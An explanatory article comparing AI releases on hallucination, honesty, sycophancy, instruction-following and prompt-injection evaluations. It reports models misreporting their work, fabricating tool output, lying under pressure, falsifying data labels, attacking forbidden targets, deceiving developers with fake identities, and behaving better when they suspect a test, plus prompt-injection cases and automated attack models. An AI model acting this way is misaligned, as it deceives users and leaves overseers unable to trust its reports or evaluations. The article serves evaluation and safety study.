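OpenAI also sorted the prompts by subject and reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with browsing on, had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays and current events. This rate is almost certainly a share of claims, since 5.8% of the model's answers overall had a major error, but a lawyer could easily read it as fewer than one bad answer in 100.

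When error rates are this low, even rare grading mistakes matter. If the grader marked one in 200 correct claims as wrong, it would add half a percentage point to every model's error rate, which is more than the gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.1 Thinking. These mistakes would largely cancel out in the difference between two releases' rates, but they would inflate both rates and make a real improvement look proportionally smaller.

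### Why GPT-5 Thinking has two sets of figures

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 Thinking got 4.5% of claims wrong and made a major error in 4.8% of answers. By December, it was reporting 1.1% and 7.3% for the same model, on a test it described in almost the same words.

OpenAI retests older models using their latest versions, which could explain a small difference but not a fourfold one. An easier batch of prompts would not explain it either, because it would probably have lowered both rates. The claim-level rate fell by three quarters, while the answer-level rate rose by half.

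A change in the grading would fit the figures better. At about 7.5 claims per answer, the August rate is roughly one wrong claim in every three answers, most of them minor. At the same length, the December rate would be one wrong claim in every 12 answers, so almost every wrong claim would have to be major and in a separate answer. A newer grader could produce this pattern by ignoring small errors, or by splitting answers into many more claims, which would make the same number of errors a smaller share of the total.

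Whatever the cause, joining the two series end to end would be misleading. It would suggest that the share of wrong claims fell sixteenfold, from 12.7% with o3 to 0.8% with GPT-5.2 Thinking. It is safer to compare models within each card and multiply the ratios. The claim-level rate fell by a factor of 2.8 from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and by a factor of 1.4 from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, or about fourfold overall. This still assumes that each ratio would have been similar on the other card's test.

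### What browsing changes

OpenAI's results on the public prompts show how much web browsing can reduce errors. The claim-level rates below come from two more charts in the GPT-5 card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model and test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| o3, broad concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o3, biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% |
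| GPT-5 Thinking, broad concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Browsing reduces errors most in biographies, which are full of arbitrary dates and places that models store badly. For o4-mini, a smaller model with less room for such facts, browsing cut the share of wrong claims in biographies from 37.7% to 5.1%. Browsing helps less with broad concepts, which many training documents explain.

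Browsing can also change which of two releases has the lower error rate. Without browsing, GPT-5.1 Thinking made major errors in 12.7% of its answers, compared with 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. But browsing reduced that share by only 31% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, compared with 57% for GPT-5 Thinking, so GPT-5.1 Thinking had the higher rate with browsing on.

This matters to customers because browsing is on by default in ChatGPT, while many API requests don't use it. After the switch to GPT-5.1 Thinking, a company whose software called the model without search could have seen fewer errors while ChatGPT users saw more. A model with a search tool can also fail by not searching, choosing an unreliable page, or misreading a good one, and a better memory doesn't fix any of these.

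### Conversations that users had flagged

In its 2026 system cards, OpenAI switched to a much harder set of prompts, taken from ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. OpenAI removes identifying details and measures how often a newer model makes errors in the same conversations.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that answers contained an error only 3% less often. Taken literally, the first figure would mean that at least 19% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong, because the share of correct claims can't exceed 100% after growing by 23%. OpenAI more likely means that the share of wrong claims fell by 23%.

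OpenAI attributes the gap between the two figures to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. If errors were independent and GPT-5.4 made errors in anywhere from 10% to 80% of these answers, the formula implies that GPT-5.5 made about a fifth to a quarter more claims per answer. This fits its behaviour on short questions, where it seldom responded that it didn't know.

The figure that matters depends on how the reader uses the answer. The newsletter writer karozieminski points to research and regulatory references, where a single fabricated citation can do damage. A lawyer who must check every reference before filing gains little from a 3% reduction. Someone skimming an answer for ideas gets more facts, each slightly more reliable than before.

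OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model that became ChatGPT's default, are harder to interpret. According to The Verge (2026), OpenAI said the model produced 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult conversations that users had flagged, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. These figures could refer to the share of claims that were wrong or to the number of wrong claims, which a model can reduce by writing less. They also don't show how many errors remain.

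OpenAI changed what it reported with GPT-5.6. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measures whether an answer contains any error and whether it repeats the specific error that the user had flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged ones significantly less often. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

Neither result proves that Sol's individual claims are more reliable. On the same health test that showed GPT-5.1's wordiness, Sol's answers averaged 1,764 characters, against 2,313 for GPT-5.5. If Sol's answers were also shorter in the flagged conversations, that could explain a slight fall in the share of answers with any error. The second measure has a different limitation, because a model can avoid the flagged mistake and make a new one in the same answer.

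Error rates on this set are far higher than in everyday use because every conversation was selected for an error that an earlier model made, so they can't be used to estimate ChatGPT's overall error rate. The set also includes only errors that someone noticed, so it probably has too many from subjects that users know well and too few plausible falsehoods.

A test set made from old models' failures also makes new models look better than they are. Suppose two equally reliable models are tested on the same 1,000 conversations. Each makes an error in 100 of them, and in 50 conversations both do. A tester who gives the new model only the 100 conversations where the old one failed will find 50 errors, so the new model will seem to make half as many errors. If the tester had collected the new model's failures instead, the old model would have seemed to make half as many.

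Running the old model again reduces the bias, because it won't repeat every mistake, but the prompts still concentrate on areas where it tends to fail. The measure of repeated errors is especially prone to this bias, since it counts only mistakes that an earlier model made.

How much this helped GPT-5.5 depends on which models made the flagged errors. If GPT-5.4 made most of them, the comparison was biased against it. If older models did, GPT-5.4 would have shared much of GPT-5.5's advantage. OpenAI says only that the errors came from its "prior models".

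OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For one safety test, it used prompts that attacking programs had written to trick earlier GPT models into giving unsafe help. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is to be expected given how it obtained the prompts. The same caution applies to the flagged conversations. A new release that does no better on them than its predecessor is a bad sign, but a modest improvement is weak evidence of fewer errors in ordinary conversations.

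### Faithfulness to a document

All of these tests compare claims with what the grader finds on the web. When a user supplies a document and asks for a summary, the standard is the document itself. Suppose a museum's leaflet gives its closing time as five, but the museum now closes at six. A summary of the leaflet is faithful if it says five and unfaithful if it says six, even though six is now correct.

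Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools, runs a public leaderboard for this kind of error. Each model summarises the same set of documents using only the information in them, and a program trained by Vectara judges whether each summary is consistent with its source. Vectara's "hallucination rate" is an answer-level rate, the share of summaries that fail this check. Vectara also publishes how often each model produced a summary and how long the summaries were, which helps readers spot models that score well by refusing difficult documents or writing very little. In late 2025 Vectara switched to longer and harder documents, so scores from before and after the switch aren't comparable.

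FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, covers more kinds of request. The model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and has to summarise it, answer a question about it or rewrite part of it. Three models, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, judge the answers, to limit the effect of any model favouring its own style. They first disqualify answers that don't properly address the request, so a model can't score well with one safe but useless sentence. They then check whether the document supports everything in the answer.

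Better training data can raise a model's score on closed-book tests without making its summaries more faithful to the source document. Extra knowledge can even make a summary less faithful, because the model may add a correct detail that the document doesn't contain. Google's later FACTS suite reflects this difference between knowledge and faithfulness by testing memory, search, images and supplied documents separately.

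GPT-5.1 Thinking made major errors in fewer answers than GPT-5 Thinking when it had to rely on memory, but in more answers when it could read web pages. Browsing isn't a pure test of faithfulness, because the grader checks the answer against the web as a whole and not against the pages the model read. Still, the results show that the ability to remember facts and the ability to use retrieved text can change in opposite directions.

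GPT-5's fast model also had mixed results. With browsing on, it got a smaller share of claims wrong than GPT-4o on prompts resembling ChatGPT traffic. When the models wrote biographies from memory, OpenAI found that 6.9% of the fast model's claims were wrong, compared with 5.6% of GPT-4o's. On SimpleQA, which also tests memory, OpenAI found that the fast model had a lower error rate than GPT-4o (47% compared with 52%) and slightly higher accuracy.

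In the short-question memory test, each question specifies a fact, and a model that can't recall it can decline to answer. In the biography test, the model selects which facts to include, so it can avoid errors by leaving out a doubtful date or add them by filling a gap with a guess. A release can recall slightly more facts than its predecessor and still be less careful about which claims it includes.

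## Testing whether a model misstates what it knows or what it did

To test honesty rather than accuracy, a tester needs evidence of what the model believes or has done. That evidence can be the model's answer to a neutral question, or a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran.

### How MASK separates lies from mistakes

MASK is a public test of whether a model will state things it believes to be false when a prompt gives it a reason to. The tester first asks a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then asks about the same fact in a separate conversation while pressing the model to say something else. The tester then compares the two answers.

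Suppose the question is whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. In the neutral conversation, the model correctly answers no. In the second conversation, the system prompt tells the model that it sells tours of the Wall and must never disappoint a customer. A customer then asks the same question. If the model answers yes, it has lied, because it answered no in the neutral conversation.

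A less knowledgeable model might believe the myth and answer yes both times. Its answer to the customer would be just as false, but it would be an honest mistake. Honesty depends only on whether the two answers match, and the tester needs the true answer only to measure accuracy.

A release can therefore know more than its predecessor and still be less honest. Imagine 100 questions like this one, each pushing the model towards a falsehood. The old release knows the truth on 50 and the new release on 80, and each believes the falsehood on the rest. Both state the falsehood on one in five of the questions where they know the truth, which is 10 questions for the old release and 16 for the new one.

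| | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where it knows the truth | 50 | 80 |
| Lies | 10 | 16 |
| Honest mistakes | 50 | 20 |
| All false statements | 60 | 36 |
| Honesty rate | 90% | 84% |

The new release tells customers far fewer falsehoods than the old one, but more lies. A model can't lie about a fact it has wrong, so the new release has more opportunities to lie because it gets more facts right. It is no more likely than the old one to lie when it knows the truth. To test whether the new release lies more readily, testers should therefore compare the two only on questions where both know the truth.

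The method works only if the neutral answer reflects what the model believes. If the model is guessing, its answer may change from one attempt to the next, so careful testers ask several times in different words. But a model that told the same lie in every conversation would still pass. And if the score penalizes only lies, a model that changes the subject does as well as one that tells the truth.

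### MASK results for Claude models

Anthropic ran the public part of MASK on Claude Mythos Preview and four earlier models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the system card, gives the honesty rates from Anthropic's chart. Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored 95.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1%.

Opus 4.6 was a regression from Opus 4.5. Anthropic describes its score as slightly lower, but the share of dishonest answers roughly doubled, from 4.6% to 9.7%. Mythos Preview only returned to the level of Opus 4.5, so comparing it with Opus 4.6 alone would make that recovery look like new progress.

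A model can know more without lying more. Mythos Preview correctly answered 60.1% of Anthropic's own set of hard factual questions, compared with 41% for Opus 4.6, and was also more honest on MASK. Haiku 4.5, a small model that knows much less, had the same honesty rate as Mythos Preview.

Anthropic used MASK's public questions and not its private ones, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

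### Questions that assume something false

Anthropic's false-premise test also compares two answers from the same model, but puts the model under less pressure. The questions refer to concepts, theories or research that don't exist. A tester might invent a "Harlow–Voss effect" in baking and ask directly whether it exists. In the second question, the tester treats the effect as real and asks how bakers use it to get a better crust.

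If a model says an effect does not exist but then explains how bakers use it, Anthropic counts this as dishonest because the model seems to be telling the user what they want to hear. A model that treats the effect as real in both answers is wrong but consistent.

Some of these failures may have a more innocent explanation. The direct question prompts the model to check whether the effect exists, while the indirect one directs its attention to bread, so it may answer without checking. The user is misled either way, but training a model to check a question's premises differs from training it not to please people.

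According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview had an honesty rate of 80.0% on this test, up from 76.0% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic's caption calls the measure a "dishonesty rate", which is almost certainly a mistake. That label would make Mythos Preview the worst of the models, but the text below the caption describes it as the most consistent model and the most likely to challenge a false premise.

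These scores can't be compared with those in the Opus 4.6 system card, which used an earlier version of the test. Models scored too high on that version for it to distinguish between them, so Anthropic made the test much harder.

| Model | Honest on false premises | Honest on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.7% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 90.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.0% | 95.4% |

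Haiku 4.5 is tied for first on MASK but is last by almost 20 points on false premises. So a model can resist an instruction to lie and still go along with a user's mistaken assumption. Anyone who claims that one release is "more honest" than another needs to name the test.

### Giving in to a user who is wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users. To test for it on facts, a tester can ask whether a whale shark is a fish and, after the model answers yes, insist that it is a mammal. The tester then measures how often the model abandons a correct answer.

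A fair test also includes cases where the model is wrong and the user is right, because otherwise the model that changed its answers least would get the best score. If the model changes its answer, the tester can ask the same question in a new conversation. If the model then gives its original answer again, it probably made the change to please the user, not because it was persuaded.

OpenAI measures sycophancy more broadly, by scoring replies in conversations that resemble real ones. Its GPT-5 system card lists scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for GPT-5 Thinking, where lower is better. The GPT-4o score is for the version in use after OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update in spring 2025.

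Sycophancy on the fixed test messages fell by 64% from GPT-4o to the fast model. In early trials with real users, OpenAI found that it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. This suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the test messages. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If it used similar graders in training and in both evaluations, the model could have learnt to avoid only the kinds of flattery they detect.

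### Broken tools and unfinished work

It is easier to test whether a model misreports what it did than whether it misstates what it knows, because the tester controls the tools and can see how the model used them. OpenAI's broken-search test gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but makes the search tool unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model fails to acknowledge this in its final message. A model can fail the test even if its answer from memory is correct, because the user would reasonably assume it had looked the answer up.

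OpenAI's coding-deception test counts misleading statements in the model's final message after a programming task. The model might claim to have finished work it didn't do, to have used a tool it didn't have, or to still be working in the background. It might also report that all tests pass when the log shows it never ran them.

Anthropic tests for similar failures, which it calls "input hallucinations". It wrote 500 prompts that ask the model to do something, such as run code or read a file, without giving it the tool it needs. Another 500 leave out necessary context, for example by mentioning an attachment that isn't there. Earlier Claude models often made up both the command and its output, as if a real tool had run. Mythos Preview usually told the user it lacked the tool, and sometimes offered a command for the user to run.

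Whether such inventions are dishonest depends partly on the definition. Anthropic presents them as the model failing to understand what tools and information it has, which suggests confusion. OpenAI's definition of deception covers any reply that misrepresents the model's actions, so a confused model would count as deceptive. A developer that reports a fall in "hallucinations" may therefore have measured the same thing as one that reports a fall in "deception".

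*Honesty & Hallucinations* lists how often each model avoided inventing anything when a tool was missing: 84.8% for Mythos Preview, 61.8% for Haiku 4.5, 35.1% for Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had chosen prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to fail, which biases the comparison against Opus 4.6. The same bias affects OpenAI's collection of conversations in which users flagged errors. The comparison with Haiku 4.5 is probably fairer, though Haiku 4.5 may share some of Opus 4.6's weaknesses. When context was missing, Mythos Preview avoided inventing it 93.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier model.

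Deciding whether a summary of finished work is misleading takes judgement, and the judge is often another model. Anthropic tested whether Claude models grade each other leniently by asking them to grade transcripts of a model at work. A small Claude model had produced all the transcripts, but Anthropic described each one to the graders as the work of either Claude or another company's model. Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably better marks to work described as Claude's. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the bias was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This bias matters most when comparing models from different developers, since a Claude grader would presumably favour two Claude releases about equally.

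### From o3 to GPT-5

The GPT-5 system card reports that o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't and made up past experiences. OpenAI ran four tests to compare o3 with GPT-5 Thinking.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies, missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions it declined to answer | 44% | 53% |

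For the missing-image test, OpenAI took questions about charts and removed the charts. o3 misled the user in 87% of its replies, for example by describing or interpreting something it couldn't see. OpenAI's coding tasks included 11 kinds of obstacle, such as a missing network connection, and GPT-5 Thinking was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of them.

The last row comes from AbstentionBench, a test by Kirichenko and colleagues that includes questions that have false premises or don't give enough information. GPT-5 Thinking tried to answer 47% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 56% for o3. This is a much smaller improvement than on the other tests. The measure doesn't include how often either model declined a question that did have an answer.

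OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 Thinking during training for admitting that it couldn't complete a task, which probably explains much of the difference. The three tests with the largest gains closely resemble the training tasks. Customers still benefit, because tools also break in real use. But the results on unanswerable questions suggest that the training didn't fully carry over to other situations where the model should admit that it can't answer.

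### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its coding work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, with both models at maximum reasoning effort. Astra failed to mention the missing search tool a tenth as often as Sol.

OpenAI deliberately chose coding tasks likely to provoke dishonesty, and warns that the rates don't show how often users would encounter it. It also left out the standard developer prompt that its products use to discourage such behaviour. ChatGPT users should therefore see fewer false reports than the tests found. Companies that use the model with their own prompts may not have the same protection.

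OpenAI gives only the ratios in its text and shows the underlying rates in charts. A tenfold improvement could be a drop from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

On September 22, OpenAI added results for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, using slightly updated versions of the tests.

| Old and new model | Coding deception, old ÷ new | Unacknowledged search failure, old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|
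| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, original tests | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, updated tests | nearly 8 | nearly 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, updated tests | more than 3 | nearly 3 |

The first row comes from a different version of the tests, so these results don't establish that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra. Updating a test can noticeably change the same model's score. On another of OpenAI's tests, which checks whether a model respects a blocked command, the update raised GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 5% to 7.3%.

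A reader cannot multiply the gain from o3 to GPT-5 by the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra to get the total gain from o3 to Astra, because neither comparison measures how honesty changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Later Claude releases

Anthropic's honesty tests have also changed. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, still includes the false-premise tests and MASK. It adds tests of whether the model lies about its identity and whether it summarises its code honestly. Across Anthropic's tests of behaviour, which cover much more than honesty, Mythos 5 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview.

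The same card describes failures in Anthropic's own use of Mythos 5. In one, the model claimed to have tested its work end to end when it hadn't. In another, it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security problem. Individual cases can't give an error rate, but these show that the failures OpenAI tries to provoke also happen during ordinary work.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 keeps MASK but has no separate false-premise test. It has sections on overconfidence and on whether the model reports flawed results uncritically. Anthropic found a "surprising number" of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. MASK is poorly suited to detecting such cases because a model can exaggerate its confidence without asserting the opposite of what it believes.

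Opus 5 was also more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinated facts slightly more often, which is possible if it abstains less.

### Does GPT-6 Astra recognise the tests?

Critics outside OpenAI argue that Astra's good scores may show only that it behaves well when it thinks someone is testing it. Astra's written reasoning often mentions the possibility of a test, and many of the tests look artificial. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, the scores will overstate how honest it is with real users.

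The largest improvements came in the most contrived tests. In one, OpenAI placed a tempting but forbidden target next to a very hard hacking task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. The rate of harmful outcomes fell much less, from 8.0% to 3.0%, in simulated office software where the models had the instructions about asking for approval that users' agents normally receive.

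This pattern is weaker evidence than it may seem. Without the approval instructions, the rate in the office tests fell more than fivefold, from 18.8% to 3.4%. The pattern would also appear if OpenAI had trained Astra more heavily on problems like those in the contrived tests.

Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, raised a similar concern after testing a near-final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld corrections. Apollo still concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing was brief and Astra often showed that it suspected a test.

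For test recognition alone to explain OpenAI's honesty results, Astra would have to recognise 75% of the tests to account for the fourfold difference in coding, and 90% to account for the tenfold difference in search. This assumes that Astra is as dishonest as Sol when it doesn't recognise a test and perfectly honest when it does, and that Sol never recognises a test. Under these assumptions, if Astra recognises a share *r* of the tests, Sol's rate of dishonesty is 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) times Astra's. If Sol sometimes recognised the tests too, the required shares would be higher.

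At maximum effort, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Under the same assumptions, that rate would produce only a twofold difference. The comparison is rough because Apollo used different tests. Astra might also recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. Still, recognition would have to be very common to account for the whole improvement. A missing search tool is also an ordinary fault, so it gives the model less reason to suspect a test than a planted target does.

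Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave well. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and its actions included creating fake identities to deceive software developers. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. The institute couldn't tell how much this influenced Astra's actions, but a model may well behave worse if it believes that nobody can be harmed.

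On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card's section on these tests. It added that finding no failures in a test doesn't prove a model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should account for evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. In the card, OpenAI also advises treating a test much like one the model saw during training if the model reasons about how it will be graded.

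In its revision, OpenAI also identified tests it had built after Astra finished training, including the one with blocked commands, so good results on those can't come from training on the same tests. In the card, OpenAI doesn't say this about the coding-deception or broken-search tests. It had trained GPT-5 on broken tools a year earlier, so Astra may have learnt to report broken tools without becoming more honest in general. A new test with unfamiliar faults could help settle this, but only if the model couldn't tell that it was a test.

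## Testing whether a new release still follows instructions

Testers separately measure whether a model meets explicit constraints on its output, obeys the right party when instructions conflict, and stays within what the user asked for, because a new release can improve at one of these and get worse at another. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for four and confirm in one sentence. The assistant would fail at the first if it confirmed in four paragraphs, at the second if it added the tasting menu because of an instruction to AI assistants on the restaurant's website, and at the third if it booked the right table but then canceled another reservation it noticed in the user's calendar.

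### Constraints that a program can check

A short program can check whether a reply follows some instructions, such as "answer in fewer than 100 words" or "include the word 'kiwi'". It counts the words or searches for "kiwi", so no person or other model has to grade the reply.

IFEval (2023) made this kind of test standard. It has 541 prompts, each combining a task with one or more constraints. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training models with automatic checks, counts 25 types of constraint in IFEval and reports that 305 prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three.

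IFEval has a strict score, which checks the reply as written, and a loose score, which also accepts a reply that passes once its first line, last line or some formatting marks are removed. Suppose a customer's software needs replies containing only JSON (a structured data format), and a new release starts putting "Here is your data:" above it. The reply passes the loose check but fails the strict one, and the software probably can't read it. If a release's strict score falls while its loose score holds steady, added remarks or formatting are a likely cause.

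Testers can report the share of constraints a model meets or the share of prompts on which it meets all of them. The choice matters more on newer tests with more constraints per prompt. *LIFT* (2026) describes one such test, ComplexConstraints, whose public prompts have 10 to 40 criteria each. If a model meets each of 40 criteria 98% of the time, and its failures are independent, it meets all 40 in about 45% of its replies. At 99% per criterion, that share rises to about 67%, so a developer could accurately report the same improvement as one percentage point or as 22.

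### Why testers moved from IFEval to IFBench

By 2025 IFEval was saturated. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that even some small models, with two billion parameters, scored above 80%. Many developers had trained their models on artificial examples of such constraints, sometimes using IFEval's own 25 types. A high score could therefore reflect practice on those types rather than a general ability to follow instructions.

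Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench from 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They attached these to 300 requests from real chatbot conversations and had people check that each constraint suited its request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50%.

IFBench has lasted longer than most tests. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2, the research institute where much of the IFBench team works, that most tests in his company's overall index saturate within about six months. The highest IFBench score was 82.9% in May 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* listed a top score of 83.3% in late November. GPT-6 Astra wasn't in the top three, so its score is at most 82.9% if Artificial Analysis has tested it.

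### IFBench scores for successive releases

In May, Ai2 published Artificial Analysis's scores for two pairs of successive releases, one pair from OpenAI and one from xAI, the maker of Grok.

| Developer | Older release | Newer release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 73.9% | GPT-5.5: 75.9% | +2.0 points |
| xAI | Grok 4.20: 82.9% | Grok 4.3: 81.3% | −1.6 points |

On a test of 300 prompts, these changes amount to about six more successes for OpenAI and five fewer for xAI, so chance could account for either.

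The apparent regression at xAI may also depend on the reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis later listed Grok 4.3 at 83.3% with "medium" effort, slightly above Grok 4.20. Ai2 didn't say which effort level produced the 81.3%.

Differences between developers were much larger. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, at least 17 points below GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 is far more capable than Haiku 4.5 and tied with GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but its IFBench score doesn't reflect this. Jackson attributes this to developers training heavily on coding and tool use, where progress rarely improves a model's handling of complex instructions. Customers therefore can't assume that a generally stronger release will keep better to a required format.

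### When obeying a constraint spoils the answer

Programs that check whether a reply meets a prompt's constraints don't measure the reply's quality. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models by rewarding them for passing such checks, then gave one a maths problem about a flower shop's profits. The prompt also required at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The model repeated the keywords in bold and never solved the problem.

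The scores of Tülu 3, a small open model, show the same trade-off. Training raised its IFEval score from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models answer ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for good answers raised the AlpacaEval score to 31.6 but lowered the IFBench score to 30%.

A tester who sees a large gain on IFBench should have someone grade the same replies on how well they do the task, ignoring the constraints. If those grades are lower than the previous release's, the new release may be meeting the constraints in ways that make its replies worse at the task.

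### Constraints that arrive later in a conversation

People often add a constraint after seeing an answer. IFBench tests this case with a three-turn version. The user sets a task, an answer follows, and the user asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint.

Pyatkin and colleagues tried this version on two small Qwen models that they had trained to follow constraints, one starting from a raw pretrained model and the other from a chat-trained model.

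| Starting point | Constraint given with the task | Constraint given as a rewrite request |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained model | 55.8% | 50.0% |
| Chat-trained model | 45.9% | 71.7% |

The raw model led by 10 points on single requests and trailed by 22 on rewrites. These are research models, not commercial releases, but the reversal gives a company whose customers revise drafts good reason to test a new release on revisions.

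### Deciding whose instruction wins

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, the full ranking of the sources that can give a model instructions. The provider's system message comes first, followed by the developer's message, the user's message, and third-party text that tools return, such as web pages and emails.

The rule starts with every possible reply and keeps only those that satisfy the system message. It then narrows the set using the developer's instructions, then the user's, then any in the tool text. It skips any instruction that would leave no replies.

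For example, suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN, the developer asks for one-sentence replies, and the user demands the PIN. No reply can satisfy both the system message and the user, so the model ignores the user's demand and declines in one sentence. If the user had asked for a reply in French instead, the model would have complied, because a French reply can follow both earlier instructions.

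Third-party text is harder to handle. If a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email tells the model to forward it to a stranger, the model could do both without breaking an explicit instruction. OpenAI therefore looks in particular for tasks outside the user's original request when it tests planted instructions.

A test of the instruction hierarchy has to separate disobedience from lack of skill. A model that writes 900 words when the system message requires 1,000 may be bad at counting. Guo and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using easy instructions, such as including a particular word, so that a failure probably means the model obeyed the wrong party.

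A model can also pass this kind of test by refusing too much. If it declines every request involving a password, it will never reveal one it should keep secret, but it will also fail users who are entitled to theirs. Guo and colleagues therefore include harmless requests that look forbidden. GPT-5-Mini handled 79% of these correctly before the researchers gave it extra training on conflicting instructions, and all of them afterwards.

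The training had uneven effects on OpenAI's other tests of conflicting instructions. GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 84% to 95% when the system message conflicted with the user's, and from 83% to 95% when the developer's message conflicted with the user's. It stayed at 86% when the system message conflicted with the developer's, and an average across the three tests would have hidden this. In ordinary conversations, graders preferred the retrained model to an older OpenAI model, o1, 66% of the time, down from 71% before the training. Teaching the model to obey the hierarchy better may have made its everyday answers slightly worse.

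### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions to take control of a model. OpenAI tested several releases against attacks planted in data from connected apps, and against stronger attacks planted in search results and the output of other software functions. The table shows the share of attacks each release resisted.

| Release | Connected apps | Search and functions |
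|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |

By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had dropped both tests because they were saturated. It now uses attacks from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompts that break other models. In a direct attack, a user tries to override the system or developer message, while in an indirect attack, the attacker's instruction is in third-party text.

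According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, so it failed on 0.01% and 0.21%. Astra had about four fewer failures per 10,000 direct attacks, and OpenAI considers that test saturated too. On indirect attacks, Sol failed about 18 times as often as Astra.

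OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra's training included similar attacks. Gray Swan, an outside company, tested both models with 1,810 attacks of its own. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 27.0% of scenarios against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. This threefold improvement is much smaller than the one on OpenAI's test.

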